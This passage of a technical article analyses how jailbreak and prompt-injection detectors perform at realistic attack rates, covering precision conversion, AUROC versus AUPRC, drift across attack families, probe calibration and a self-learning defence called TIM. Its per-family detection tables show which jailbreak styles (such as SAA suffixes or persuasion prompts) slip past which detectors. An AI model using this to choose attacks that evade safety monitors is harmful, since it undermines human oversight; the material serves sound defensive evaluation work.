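| Jailbreak share | Highest FPR for 50% precision | Highest FPR for 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.6% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 0.96% | 0.11% |
| 0.1% | 0.095% | 0.011% |
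| 0.01% | 0.0095% | 0.0011% |

The relation is easier to remember in terms of odds, the chance that a request is an attempt divided by the chance that it is benign:

odds after a flag = odds before the flag × TPR/FPR.

The detector in the first table has a likelihood ratio (TPR/FPR) of 95, which means a flag multiplies the odds of a jailbreak attempt by 95. At a share of 0.1%, the odds rise from 1:999 to 95:999, or about 1:10.5. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies the same reasoning to tools that predict which defendants will commit violence. If 3% of defendants do, a tool needs a likelihood ratio of at least 32 for its warnings to be right half the time. A jailbreak detector needs a ratio of 999 to reach the same precision at a share of 0.1%.

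Raising the TPR is worthwhile because it catches more attempts, but it does little for precision because the TPR can't exceed 100%. At a share of 0.1%, raising the TPR from 95% to 100% lifts precision from 8.7% to 9.1%, while halving the FPR instead lifts precision to 16%.

The operator can also raise the share by applying the detector only where attempts are concentrated. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests limiting some defences against deepfake fraud to high-value decisions. A two-stage jailbreak filter works similarly. Suppose the share is 0.1% and a low-compute first stage passes 5.5% of traffic to the second, as in Anthropic's newest system. If that 5.5% includes 95% of the attempts, the share in the second stage's traffic is 1.7%, and a detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1% has a precision of about 63% there. This figure is optimistic because the first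 stage passes on the benign requests that look most suspicious, and the second would probably flag more than 1% of them.

A very low FPR is also hard to verify. If a detector raises no false alarms on 500 benign prompts, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true FPR is below about 0.6%. With a TPR of 95% and a share of 0.1%, precision could still be as low as 14%. Showing that the FPR is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 benign prompts with no false alarms.

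### Converting results from balanced tests

Published test sets often contain a far higher share of attacks than real traffic is likely to. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or misbehaving AI agents. An agent is hijacked when, for example, it obeys instructions an attacker planted in an email. In the test sets that mixed attacks or anomalies with normal samples, the attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the total. None of the evaluations varied this share.

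Tests on malicious prompts also seem to be roughly balanced between malicious and benign samples. The benchmark in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) has 105,000 samples from 18 datasets, 47% of them malicious. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses equal numbers of benign and jailbreak prompts in all its evaluations.

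Testing on a balanced set makes sense because 1,000 prompts then include enough of each class to estimate both error rates, whereas 1,000 random requests at a share of 0.1% would include about one attempt. If the error rates are constant, the true-positive and false-positive rates measured on a balanced set apply at any share, but accuracy and precision have to be recalculated for the new share.

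Zhang and colleagues' detector, MTK, tracks how a prompt's nearest neighbours change across the model's layers. It catches 95% of jailbreak prompts at a false-positive rate (FPR) of 5%, so its precision is 95% on a balanced set. If jailbreak attempts made up 1% of traffic, its precision would be 16%, and at 0.1% it would be 1.9%. Researchers often compare detectors at an FPR of 5%, but an operator could choose a stricter threshold, which would miss more attempts.

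If a paper gives only a detector's accuracy, readers can't calculate its accuracy or precision at a different share. On a balanced set, accuracy is the average of TPR and 1 − FPR, and many pairs of rates have the same average. An accuracy of 97% could come from a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%, or from a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 5%. When jailbreak attempts make up 0.1% of traffic, the first detector has a precision of 8.7% and the second 1.9%.

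Precision is easier. In a balanced test the odds before a flag are 1, so the odds after it equal the likelihood ratio. A balanced precision P therefore converts to any share π by

odds after a flag = P/(1 − P) × π/(1 − π).

OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* provides a case to try this on. It documents a guardrail that asks a language model whether a conversation contains a jailbreak attempt. Plain harmful requests don't count, as in the definition used here, because OpenAI leaves those to a separate filter. OpenAI tested the guardrail on 4,000 conversations, half of them attempts. With the default model, gpt-4.1-mini, precision is 0.968 at a TPR of 90%. The implied FPR is 0.90 × 0.032/0.968, or about 3%. The same conversion for all four models that OpenAI tested gives:

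| Model | Precision in OpenAI's balanced test | At a share of 1% | At a share of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 99.9% | 91% | 50% |
| gpt-5 | 99.3% | 59% | 12% |
| gpt-4.1-mini (default) | 96.8% | 23% | 2.9% |
| gpt-5-mini | 83.2% | 4.8% | 0.5% |

In the balanced test, gpt-4.1 and gpt-5 differ by 0.6 percentage points. If jailbreak attempts made up 0.1% of traffic, half of gpt-4.1's flags would be correct, but only about an eighth of gpt-5's would be.

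The 50% estimate is very uncertain because a precision of 99.9% in this test corresponds to only about two false alarms among 2,000 benign conversations. The 95% confidence interval for the true false-positive rate runs from about 0.01% to 0.36%, so the precision at a share of 0.1% could be between about 22% and 89%.

According to OpenAI, the default model catches no attempts at an FPR of 1%. At a TPR of 95%, its precision is 0.500, the same as if it flagged every conversation. The test gives no sign that a stricter confidence threshold would be useful for this model, although OpenAI generally advises raising the threshold when there are too many false alarms.

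Two details limit how far these conversions apply to a real service. The benign conversations are synthetic, and the detector's FPR could differ on real ones. OpenAI made them by having gpt-4.1 expand single harmless prompts into five-turn dialogues. The unit of the test is also the conversation, so π has to be the share of conversations that contain an attempt.

Abbasi and colleagues made the same kind of calculation for detectors of hijacked agents. One of their detectors, a logistic regression based on which tools an agent used and how it behaved, catches 77% of attacks with an FPR of 19%. In their nearly balanced test set, about 80% of its flags are correct. When 2% of sessions are attacks, precision is 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for each real one. When 0.1% of sessions are attacks, precision falls to 0.4%.

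They also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor that asks a language model whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. At an attack share of 2%, its precision on one benchmark is 9.6% with an open Llama model and 32% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The two versions catch almost the same proportion of attacks (90% and 88%). The difference in precision comes from the false positive rate, which is 17% with Llama and 4% with Claude.

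In an earlier version of the study, Abbasi and colleagues created each mixture by using only some of the attacks. At a 2% share, the confidence interval for one result was about two and a half times as wide as when they used every attack and adjusted the weights. Someone who already has a balanced test set therefore gets a more precise estimate from the formula than from discarding attacks.

### Guards tested at two mixtures

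*Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the same guards on two mixtures of attacked and clean product descriptions. The attacks are prompt injections, in which someone adds text to a product description to make an AI shopping assistant recommend the product. One test set has equal numbers of attacked and clean descriptions, and the other has about nine clean ones for each attacked one.

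Yin and colleagues fine-tuned a small guard called Prompt Guard on examples of these attacks. On average over seven kinds of attack, just under 3% of its flags were wrong in the balanced set and 29% in the 1:9 set. Its F1 score, which combines precision and TPR, fell from 96.9% to 81.2%. The proportion of wrong flags rose from about 40% to 87% for Llama Guard 4, a general-purpose safety filter that they didn't fine-tune.

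They attribute the fine-tuned guard's increase to the mixture, and the formula suggests that this explains most of it. Starting from the balanced result, the formula predicts that about 20% of flags would be wrong at 1:9. To reach the observed 29%, the FPR would also have to rise from just under 3% to a little over 4%. That could easily have happened, because the two sets contain different clean documents. The balanced set uses the original descriptions of the attacked products, while the 1:9 set uses the other products in the search results.

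Without fine-tuning, Prompt Guard raised no false alarms in either set, so every flag was correct at both mixtures, as the formula predicts for an FPR of zero. However, it missed nearly all attacks of five of the seven kinds.

### ROC curves and precision-recall curves

AUROC summarises the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots TPR against FPR. Neither rate depends on π, so a change in the share does not affect the curve.

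A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, which is another name for TPR. Saito and Rehmsmeier explain that each point on it corresponds to a point on the ROC curve. But precision depends on π, so the precision-recall curve falls as attempts become rarer. Its baseline, the precision of a detector that flags at random, equals π, so it falls too, from 50% in a balanced set to 9% with ten benign requests per attempt. A random detector's AUROC is 0.5 in both cases.

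The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) also changes with the attack share. For Abbasi and colleagues' logistic regression, it is 0.52 at an attack share of 10%, 0.23 at 2% and 0.16 at 1%, while AUROC remains 0.879. In a simulation in *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to validating image analysis, AUROC is 0.95 but average precision, an estimate of AUPRC, is only 0.32.

An AUPRC is hard to interpret without knowing the share of positive cases in the test set. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.702 and an AUPRC of 0.180 for a simple detector based on word frequencies. That AUPRC would be far above chance if 2% of the test cases were positive, but no better than chance if 18% were.

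The part of a ROC curve that an operator needs may be too small to see. At a share of 0.1%, a precision of 50% requires an FPR below 0.1%, which is the leftmost thousandth of the horizontal axis. AUROC averages over the whole axis, so a detector can have a high AUROC and still catch few attacks of a particular kind at a low FPR, as Tehabsim and colleagues point out.

Two hypothetical detectors show that a higher AUROC doesn't guarantee higher precision when attempts are rare. Detector A scores 60% of attempts above every benign request and can't distinguish the rest from benign traffic, so its AUROC is 0.80. Detector B scores every attempt above 90% of benign requests but below the other 10%, so its AUROC is 0.90. B can't catch any attempt without also flagging 10% of benign requests. When attempts make up 0.1% of traffic, B's precision never exceeds 1%, while A can catch 60% of attempts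 with no false alarms.

AUPRC would rank A first, but it isn't a neutral measure either. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, compare the two by writing them in the same form. Pick an attempt at random and use its score t as the threshold. Averaging over all attempts, which E denotes, gives

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR at t]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × E[(FPR at t) / (flag rate at t)].

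AUPRC divides each FPR by the flag rate, so false alarms count more at high thresholds, where the detector flags few requests, than at low ones. If an improvement to the detector swaps a benign request with the attempt ranked just below it, AUROC rises by the same amount wherever the pair was in the ranking, but AUPRC rises more if the pair was near the top.

A developer who selects detectors by AUPRC will therefore tend to choose one that clears benign requests from the top of the ranking over one that raises the scores of well-disguised attempts near the bottom. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when misses are especially harmful or when nobody knows how much harm each kind of error does. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms do much more harm than misses and fairness between groups isn't a concern. They add the fairness condition because AUPRC can favour groups in which positive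 cases are more common. For example, if attempts were much more frequent in English than in Finnish, selecting by AUPRC could improve detection in English at the expense of Finnish.

McDermott and colleagues dispute the popular claim that AUPRC is simply the better measure when positive cases are rare. They found 424 publications that make the claim, 167 of them without a citation. Their criticism does little to weaken Saito and Rehmsmeier's case for the precision-recall plot, because Saito and Rehmsmeier want readers to see how many flags will be correct, while McDermott and colleagues are mainly concerned with using the area under the curve to choose between models.

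An operator who has already chosen a threshold can calculate precision from the TPR, the FPR and π, without using either area. Since π is seldom known exactly, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of shares. In the counts from public chat logs, jailbreaks made up between 0.27% of prompts and 1.75% of opening messages. Over that range, a detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1% has a precision of 20% to 63%.

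## Why do a detector's error rates themselves move when traffic changes?

The formulas in the previous section keep the TPR and FPR constant while the jailbreak share changes. That is correct under label shift, the assumption behind black-box shift estimation. Under label shift, p(y) may change but p(x | y) stays the same, where x is a request and y is its class (attempt or benign). *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this prior probability shift and points out that error rates measured on old data are then good estimates for new data.

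*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) distinguishes label shift from two other changes. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but a given input keeps the same probability of belonging to each class. In conditional shift, the class proportions stay the same but the inputs within a class change. When a new jailbreak becomes popular, both the class proportions and the inputs within a class change. A fixed detector still gives each prompt the same verdict, but its error rates can change because it receives different prompts.

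Medical researchers call a similar problem the spectrum effect. According to *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016), a test developed where a disease is common typically has a lower TPR and FPR where the disease is rarer. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* gives two reasons why a test's TPR depends on the population: most tests apply a cut-off to a continuous measurement, and patients in different populations can be more or less severely ill. Both reasons have counterparts in jailbreak detection, but the direction of the effect is harder to predict there because the share of jailbreak attempts can rise due to a famous prompt that nearly every detector catches or a new one that most detectors miss.

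### Attack families

Tehabsim and colleagues measured how much detection varies between kinds of jailbreak. They tested four detectors that use a model's internal computations: MTK, the nearest-neighbour method described earlier; GradSafe, which compares the gradients a prompt produces with those of known safe and unsafe prompts; HiddenDetect, which looks for signs of refusal in the model's hidden states; and a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on those states. Their baseline was perplexity computed over short windows of text. They ran all five methods on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and on twelve families of published jailbreaks, none adapted to evade the detectors.

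The table shows the percentage of each family that MTK caught. The researchers had set MTK's threshold on real users' prompts from ToxicChat, allowing a false-positive rate of at most 5%.

| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA (fixed template plus a suffix) | 11% | 0.2% | 100% | 3% |
| Zulu (translation) | 3% | 75% | 69% | 11% |
| AutoDAN (evolved templates) | 94% | 96% | 11% | 74% |
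| nanoGCG (optimised suffix) | 43% | 95% | 88% | 92% |
| DrAttack (request split into parts) | 58% | 86% | 12% | 79% |
| IJP (jailbreaks found in the wild) | 96% | 94% | 94% | 73% |
| JailJudge (benchmark prompts) | 55% | 88% | 55% | 51% |
| PAIR (rewriting by another model) | 77% | 83% | 91% | 73% |
| TAP (rewriting by another model) | 80% | 92% | 82% | 82% |
| PAP (persuasion written by GPT-3.5) | 74% | 68% | 37% | 53% |
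| PAP (persuasion written by GPT-4) | 68% | 73% | 59% | 48% |
| PAP (persuasion written by Llama-2) | 24% | 41% | 32% | 27% |
| Mean of the twelve | 57% | 74% | 61% | 55% |

Some rows are based on few prompts, including the three PAP rows, which have 19 to 44 each. But SAA, Zulu, AutoDAN and DrAttack have 500 each, and MTK catches nearly all of one family while missing nearly all of another.

AUROC does not show much of this. On Llama-3, MTK has an AUROC of 0.918 for SAA but catches only one SAA prompt in 500. On Llama-2, raising the realised false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% increases SAA detection from 11% to 100%.

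The other detectors have different weaknesses. In 11 of the 16 pairings of an internal detector with a model, the detector caught less than 20% of some sizeable family at the 5% budget, even though its AUROC for that family was at least 0.85. At a 1% budget, no internal detector caught more than 42% on average across the twelve families. Windowed perplexity caught every SAA prompt on three of the models even at 1%, but it averaged only 9% to 17% across all families.

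The overall TPR is therefore a weighted average,

TPR = w₁ × TPR₁ + w₂ × TPR₂ + …,

where w₁ is the fraction of all attempts that belong to family 1, and so on. Suppose that a service using MTK on Llama-3 normally receives 1,000 attempts a day from three of the families. One day a script sends 1,000 additional SAA attempts. The detection rates below are the measured ones, and the numbers of attempts are invented.

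| Family | TPR | Normal day: attempts | Flagged | Day of the script: attempts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJP | 94% | 750 | 705 | 750 | 705 |
| PAIR | 83% | 200 | 166 | 200 | 166 |
| SAA | 0.2% | 50 | 0 | 1,050 | 2 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 871 | 2,000 | 873 |

The overall TPR falls from 87% to 44%, although the detector still catches each family at the same rate as before. If the additional attempts had been IJP prompts, the TPR would have risen to 91%.

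The operator would hardly notice the script. If the service also receives a million benign requests a day, MTK's measured FPR of 3.2% produces 32,000 false alarms, and the additional attempts add two flags to a total of nearly 33,000. Precision therefore stays at about 2.6%. If the TPR had stayed constant, doubling the number of attempts would have almost doubled precision, to 5.2%.

Treating each family's TPR as constant is a simplification. Tehabsim and colleagues built 850 SAA prompts with different harmful requests. MTK on Llama-3 caught 0.7% of them, but 97% after the researchers removed the suffixes. A modest change in how attackers write one kind of prompt can therefore affect the TPR as much as a switch to another kind.

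### Ten months of changing jailbreaks

Piet and colleagues built the JailbreaksOverTime dataset, which covers February to December 2023, to measure such changes. They drew 3,000 of its 3,900 jailbreaks from JailbreakChat, using 188 archived copies of the site to reconstruct how popular each of 76 exploits was from day to day. The other 900 come from JailbreakHub, a collection of prompts from forums and prompt-sharing sites. The researchers relabelled this collection because many of its supposed jailbreaks were role-play stories or had no harmful question attached. They added a different harmful question to nearly every jailbreak so that a detector could not succeed by memorising questions.

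They then fine-tuned a small Llama model on the first month and left it unchanged. Over the following nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, the latter at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it missed 2.5% of jailbreaks in the last month.

In this dataset, new exploits kept replacing old ones as the most common. A fixed detector's miss rate depends on which jailbreak attempts arrive, not on how many benign requests arrive with them, so the rise in misses doesn't depend on the dataset's artificial jailbreak share of 17%.

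If the detector's miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, it would miss 55 of every 1,000 jailbreak attempts instead of 2, but the precision of its alarms would hardly change. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% and jailbreaks making up 0.1% of traffic, precision would fall only from 50% to 49%. An operator who checks a sample of flagged requests would probably not discover that the detector was missing 27 times as many attempts.

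The result could overstate the drift in real traffic because Piet and colleagues let each JailbreakChat exploit enter the dataset only on the day its votes peaked, which may make new jailbreaks arrive more abruptly than they did. It could also understate the drift, because they left out conversations with several turns and jailbreaks written for a single purpose, and assumed that attackers don't adapt to the detector.

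They also tested two automated attacks that weren't in the dataset. Even when they retrained the detector every week, it caught only 9% of AutoDAN prompts and 12% of prompts made with GCG, which optimises a suffix. It missed about nine in ten of these unfamiliar attacks, whereas nine months of change in handwritten jailbreaks raised the miss rate by a few percentage points.

### Benign traffic

The FPR is also a weighted average, over kinds of benign request. Tehabsim and colleagues use "calibration transfer" to mean a threshold's ability to keep its intended FPR on a different set of benign prompts. They set each detector's threshold so that the detector would flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then measured how often it flagged benign prompts from ToxicChat.

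| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could raise a realised FPR to about 9%, but most of these figures are higher. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations also exceeded the budget. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious jailbreak wording made little difference, so a few hidden attacks among the benign prompts don't explain the result. The small calibration set doesn't explain it either, because when the researchers calibrated MTK on equally few ToxicChat prompts, its FPR was lower than with Dolly.

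Dolly prompts get lower scores than what real users type, so a threshold set on Dolly is too low for real traffic. With MTK and the linear probe, Dolly prompts also score lower because the detectors' reference data include other Dolly prompts as harmless examples. Thresholds carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat, though not exactly.

Setting the threshold on ToxicChat brought MTK's false-positive rate there back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but detectors then caught fewer attacks. MTK's average detection rate over the twelve families fell from 93% to 74% on Llama-3, and GradSafe's fell from 75% to 35% on Mistral. So when a paper sets its threshold on curated prompts, matching its reported detection rate on real traffic can mean several times as many false alarms as planned.

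Calibrating a detector on harmless prompts that look suspicious causes the opposite error. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests ProtectAI-v2, a prompt-injection detector, on a fixed set of jailbreaks. With a threshold that flags 1% of benign prompts from the same source as the jailbreaks, the detector misses 14% of the jailbreaks. With a threshold that flags 1% of NotInject, a collection of harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks, it misses 95%. The NotInject prompts score so high that the threshold has to rise above the scores of most of the jailbreaks.

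A detector's false-positive rate (FPR) depends on the mix of benign requests it receives. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on traffic from one Google product and used traffic from another for validation and testing. At a single threshold, the probe they selected wrongly flagged 0.7% of short coding prompts, 6.7% of harmless security questions and 11.5% of harmless conversations about security. If security questions made up 1% of a service's benign traffic and short coding prompts the rest, the overall FPR would be 0.76%. If a security training company joined the service and raised the share of security questions to 20%, the FPR would rise to 1.9%. If attempts were rare and the true-positive rate stayed the same, this increase would cut precision by more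 than half.

Prompt length also affects a detector's error rates. Kramár and colleagues found that a simple probe that averages its score over the whole text missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts, where the harmful passage has little effect on the average. Another probe, which used the highest-scoring tokens instead, missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, compared with 1.1% of harmless short ones, presumably because a longer text has more chances to contain a high-scoring token. A product update that lets customers paste in entire codebases could therefore drastically change a probe's TPR or FPR, even if people still want the same things from the model.

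Benign use also changes over time. *Chatbot Conversations in Physics Education* (2026) describes a university course chatbot that received at most 19 requests a day early in September and 92 on the day of the first exam. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) analyses WildChat and finds that the mix of conversation topics changes substantially over time. Neither study ran a jailbreak detector, so neither shows how much these changes would move a detector's FPR.

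### Holding out whole datasets

A detector's measured error rates can also be too low when its training and test prompts come from the same sources. *When Benchmarks Lie* estimates the size of this effect with linear probes trained on 18 datasets of malicious and benign prompts. In ordinary cross-validation, every dataset contributes to both training and testing. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains the probe on all the datasets except one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC falls from 0.996 in cross-validation to 0.912 in leave-one-dataset-out testing. Across four models, the drop ranges from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

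Part of the drop may come from pooling the scores of separately trained probes, since those scores may not be on the same scale. But accuracy at a fixed threshold also fell, by 1 to 25 points on the six datasets with official test sets.

The probes seem to rely partly on recognising which dataset a prompt comes from. Most of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so recognising the dataset is usually enough to give the right answer. It is also easy, since a separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from a model's internal features 97% of the time. However, a gap of 12.5 points remains on five datasets that mix malicious and benign prompts, so this explains only part of the problem.

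Error rates on unfamiliar datasets varied widely. The probe wrongly flagged 0.4% of Dolly prompts but 17% of emails from the energy company Enron. It caught 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench, although both consist largely of plain harmful requests, and 56% of a set of multilingual jailbreaks. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets, so no single setting would have suited them all.

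Leaving out a dataset also changes what the probe learns, so traffic alone doesn't explain these differences. The gap may be smaller for an operator who can train on its own traffic, and larger for one whose customers do something absent from all 18 datasets. The problem is hard to fix through training. Seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight or penalising the probe for using features that identify the source, changed average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points.

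### Changes to the model or the reference data

Error rates can move even when the prompts stay the same. If a detector uses a model's internal states, its error rates can change when the provider updates the model, as will eventually happen. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set the threshold of a linear probe to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then ran the same prompts through an updated version of the model without changing the probe or the threshold. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of their 18 main tests and fell by more than half in one.

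The largest increase, from 1.0% to 15.1%, occurred when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the base model. The AUROC hardly changed, falling from 0.917 to 0.911, because the scores of harmful and benign prompts rose together. When version 0.2 of the instruction-tuned model replaced version 0.1, the scores fell and the TPR dropped from 74% to 37%.

Eight of the ten large increases came from tests that updated a base model, which is a bigger change than most providers would make to a running service. Among the nine tests that started with a later version, the FPR doubled in two and halved in one. The two groups of tests also differed in how the model received its prompts, so the kind of update may not explain the whole difference.

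An operator could mistake such an update for an attack. Before the largest increase, the probe's TPR was 40% and its FPR was 1.0%. An operator who put those old rates and the new flag rate of 15.1% into the Rogan–Gladen formula would estimate that 37% of requests were harmful, even if all of them were benign.

The operator can also change error rates by updating the examples a detector relies on. MTK compares each prompt with 1,600 reference prompts, half benign and half malicious. To test how much this set matters, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious prompts with SAA-style ones and reset the threshold to keep the 5% budget.

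| Model | SAA caught before | SAA caught after | Other families caught before | Other families caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4% | 71% | 61% | 56% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 79% | 73% |
| Mistral | 44% | 32% | 47% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1% | 100% | 56% | 49% |

The "before" figures differ from those in the earlier table because they are averages over three reference sets. On Mistral, SAA detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the reference set, with the same test prompts.

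On three of the models, the new examples greatly improved detection of SAA and made detection of the other families somewhat worse, but on Mistral they made both worse. MTK learns what is normal for benign prompts and flags departures from it, so adding malicious examples changes the pattern for every prompt, including benign ones. An operator who adds examples of the latest jailbreak would therefore need to retest the detector on all the older jailbreaks.

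## What happens to a defence that learns from the traffic it receives?

A fixed detector does not learn from the attacks it receives. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes the result as a growing imbalance, because an attacker can revise a prompt after every failure while the defence stays the same. A learning defence trains on its traffic, so the jailbreak share, π, affects how long it waits for real attacks to learn from and how many of its training examples are false alarms.

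Researchers have built several defences that learn from the traffic they receive, but they tested most of them at a single jailbreak share or on attacks alone. One exception is Test-Time Immunization (TIM), which Yu and colleagues tested at several jailbreak shares.

### How TIM learns

TIM handles each request in up to five steps:

1. The model writes its answer.
2. TIM's classifier reads the special token at the end of the exchange, called a "gist" token, at a middle layer of the model and decides whether the answer is harmful. The model has already stored its computations for the rest of the text, so for an exchange of 2,000 tokens the check adds only about a thousandth to the generation time.
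3. If the classifier flags the answer, TIM pairs the prompt with a refusal and adds the pair to a "jailbreak memory". It also adds two examples to a "detection memory": the prompt with its actual answer, labelled as a jailbreak, and the prompt with a refusal, labelled as safe.
4. TIM trains the model for one step on the jailbreak memory, using 40 ordinary questions and answers for each refusal. The training changes only a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, in the last 15 layers.
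5. TIM trains the gist token and the classifier for five steps on the detection memory, mixed with the classifier's original training data.

If the classifier doesn't flag the answer, TIM stops after the second step and nothing changes.

TIM's published algorithm gives the user the original answer even after flagging it. Every jailbreak that TIM correctly learns from has therefore already succeeded, and the changed model affects only later attempts. An operator could withhold flagged answers, which would lower ASR while TIM is still learning.

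The detector reads a middle layer, and refusal training changes only later layers, so the training doesn't alter the detector's input. An earlier version without this separation did much worse, as described below.

The classifier classifies each exchange by its answer, regardless of the question. Its original training data include harmful questions with refusals, labelled as safe, and harmless questions with harmful answers, labelled as jailbreaks, but no jailbreak prompts. The classifier should therefore not flag an attempt that the model refuses.

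### Results with equal numbers of attacks and ordinary requests

Yu and colleagues used equal numbers of jailbreak attempts and ordinary requests in their main tests. Figstep puts the harmful request in an image as text, MM-SafetyBench combines such text with a generated picture, and I-FSJ fills the prompt with examples of a model answering harmful questions.

| Attack | Model | ASR without TIM | ASR with TIM | Over-refusal without TIM | Over-refusal with TIM |
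|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figstep | LLaVA-Vicuna-7B | 100% | 1.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Figstep | LLaVA-Mistral-7B | 100% | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Figstep | LLaVA-Vicuna-13B | 100% | 1.8% | 0% | 0.4% |
| MM-SafetyBench | LLaVA-Vicuna-7B | 99.8% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| MM-SafetyBench | LLaVA-Vicuna-13B | 100% | 4.8% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| I-FSJ | Llama-2-7B | 99.2% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 0.6% |
| I-FSJ | Llama-3-8B | 94.3% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

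No attack succeeded in the second half of any of these tests. TIM was less effective against GCG's optimised suffixes, whose attack success rate on Llama-2 fell from 21.5% to 7.7%.

On Llama-2 under I-FSJ, the detector had a true positive rate (TPR) of 100% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 98.9% and 0.6% without learning during the test. On Llama-3 the TPR was only 40%, yet the attack success rate (ASR) fell to 1.0%. These two figures are consistent if the TPR counts only successful jailbreaks. With slightly more than 500 attempts, an ASR of 1.0% means about five successes, and a detector that caught two of them would have a TPR of 40%. Two examples would then have been enough to teach the model to refuse the rest.

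A defence can learn from two examples more easily when all the attacks look alike, and most of the tests used one attack method at a time. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try models of 70 billion or more.

### The test at different jailbreak shares

Yu and colleagues point out that a deployed model may receive many jailbreak attempts at once, or none for a long time. They therefore ran TIM at several jailbreak shares, and they describe both the defence and the detector as "stable and effective" across them. They plot the results but don't state the shares or the measured rates in the text. They also don't explain there whether they kept the number of attempts or the total number of requests constant.

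The expected result depends on that choice. On LLaVA-Vicuna-7B, an ASR of 1.4% in 500 Figstep attempts is 7 successes, all in the first half of the test. Suppose that exactly 7 attempts succeed before the model learns to refuse the attack, and none afterwards. If a test always includes 500 attempts and varies only the number of benign requests, ASR is 1.4% at every share. If the test always has 1,000 requests, ASR is roughly

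ASR = 7 / (π × 1,000),

up to a maximum of 100%. The table also shows how long the learning phase lasts and how many false alarms enter the memory during it, assuming a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 0.1%.

| Jailbreak share | Attempts in 1,000 requests | ASR in those requests | Requests until the 7th success | False alarms stored by then | Stored examples that are real jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
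| 50% | 500 | 1.4% | 14 | 0.007 | 99.9% |
| 5% | 50 | 14% | 140 | 0.13 | 98% |
| 1% | 10 | 70% | 700 | 0.7 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 100% | 7,000 | 7 | 50% |

Reporting ASR for the second half of a test, as Yu and colleagues also do, excludes the learning phase only if the test is long enough. In a test of 1,000 requests, 1% of them jailbreak attempts, five attempts come in the second half and two of those still succeed, an ASR of 40%.

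The same number of harmful answers, 7, gets out at shares of 50%, 5% and 1%. ASR rises only because those 7 are divided by fewer attempts. A lower share does leave the model vulnerable for longer. At a share of 0.1%, a service with a million requests a day reaches the seventh success in about ten minutes, while an internal company tool with 1,000 requests a day takes a week.

A low share of jailbreak attempts also makes a fixed defence look better relative to one that learns. VLGuard, a version of the model trained in advance on harmful images, stopped every Figstep attack on LLaVA-Vicuna-7B but refused 7% of benign requests. In 1,000 requests at a share of 1%, it would stop all 10 attempts and refuse about 69 benign requests. TIM would let 7 attempts through and refuse no benign requests, if its over-refusal rate stayed at zero. At a share of 50%, TIM would still let 7 attempts through but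 stop the other 493.

The model needed the 7 successes to learn just one kind of attack. Training on Figstep only reduced its compliance with MM-SafetyBench attacks from nearly 100% to 84%, although training on MM-SafetyBench protected it completely against Figstep. If a service receives ten kinds of attack, each takes 7 successes to learn, and learning one doesn't help against the others, then 70 attempts succeed, and the rarest kind keeps working the longest.

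### False alarms become training data

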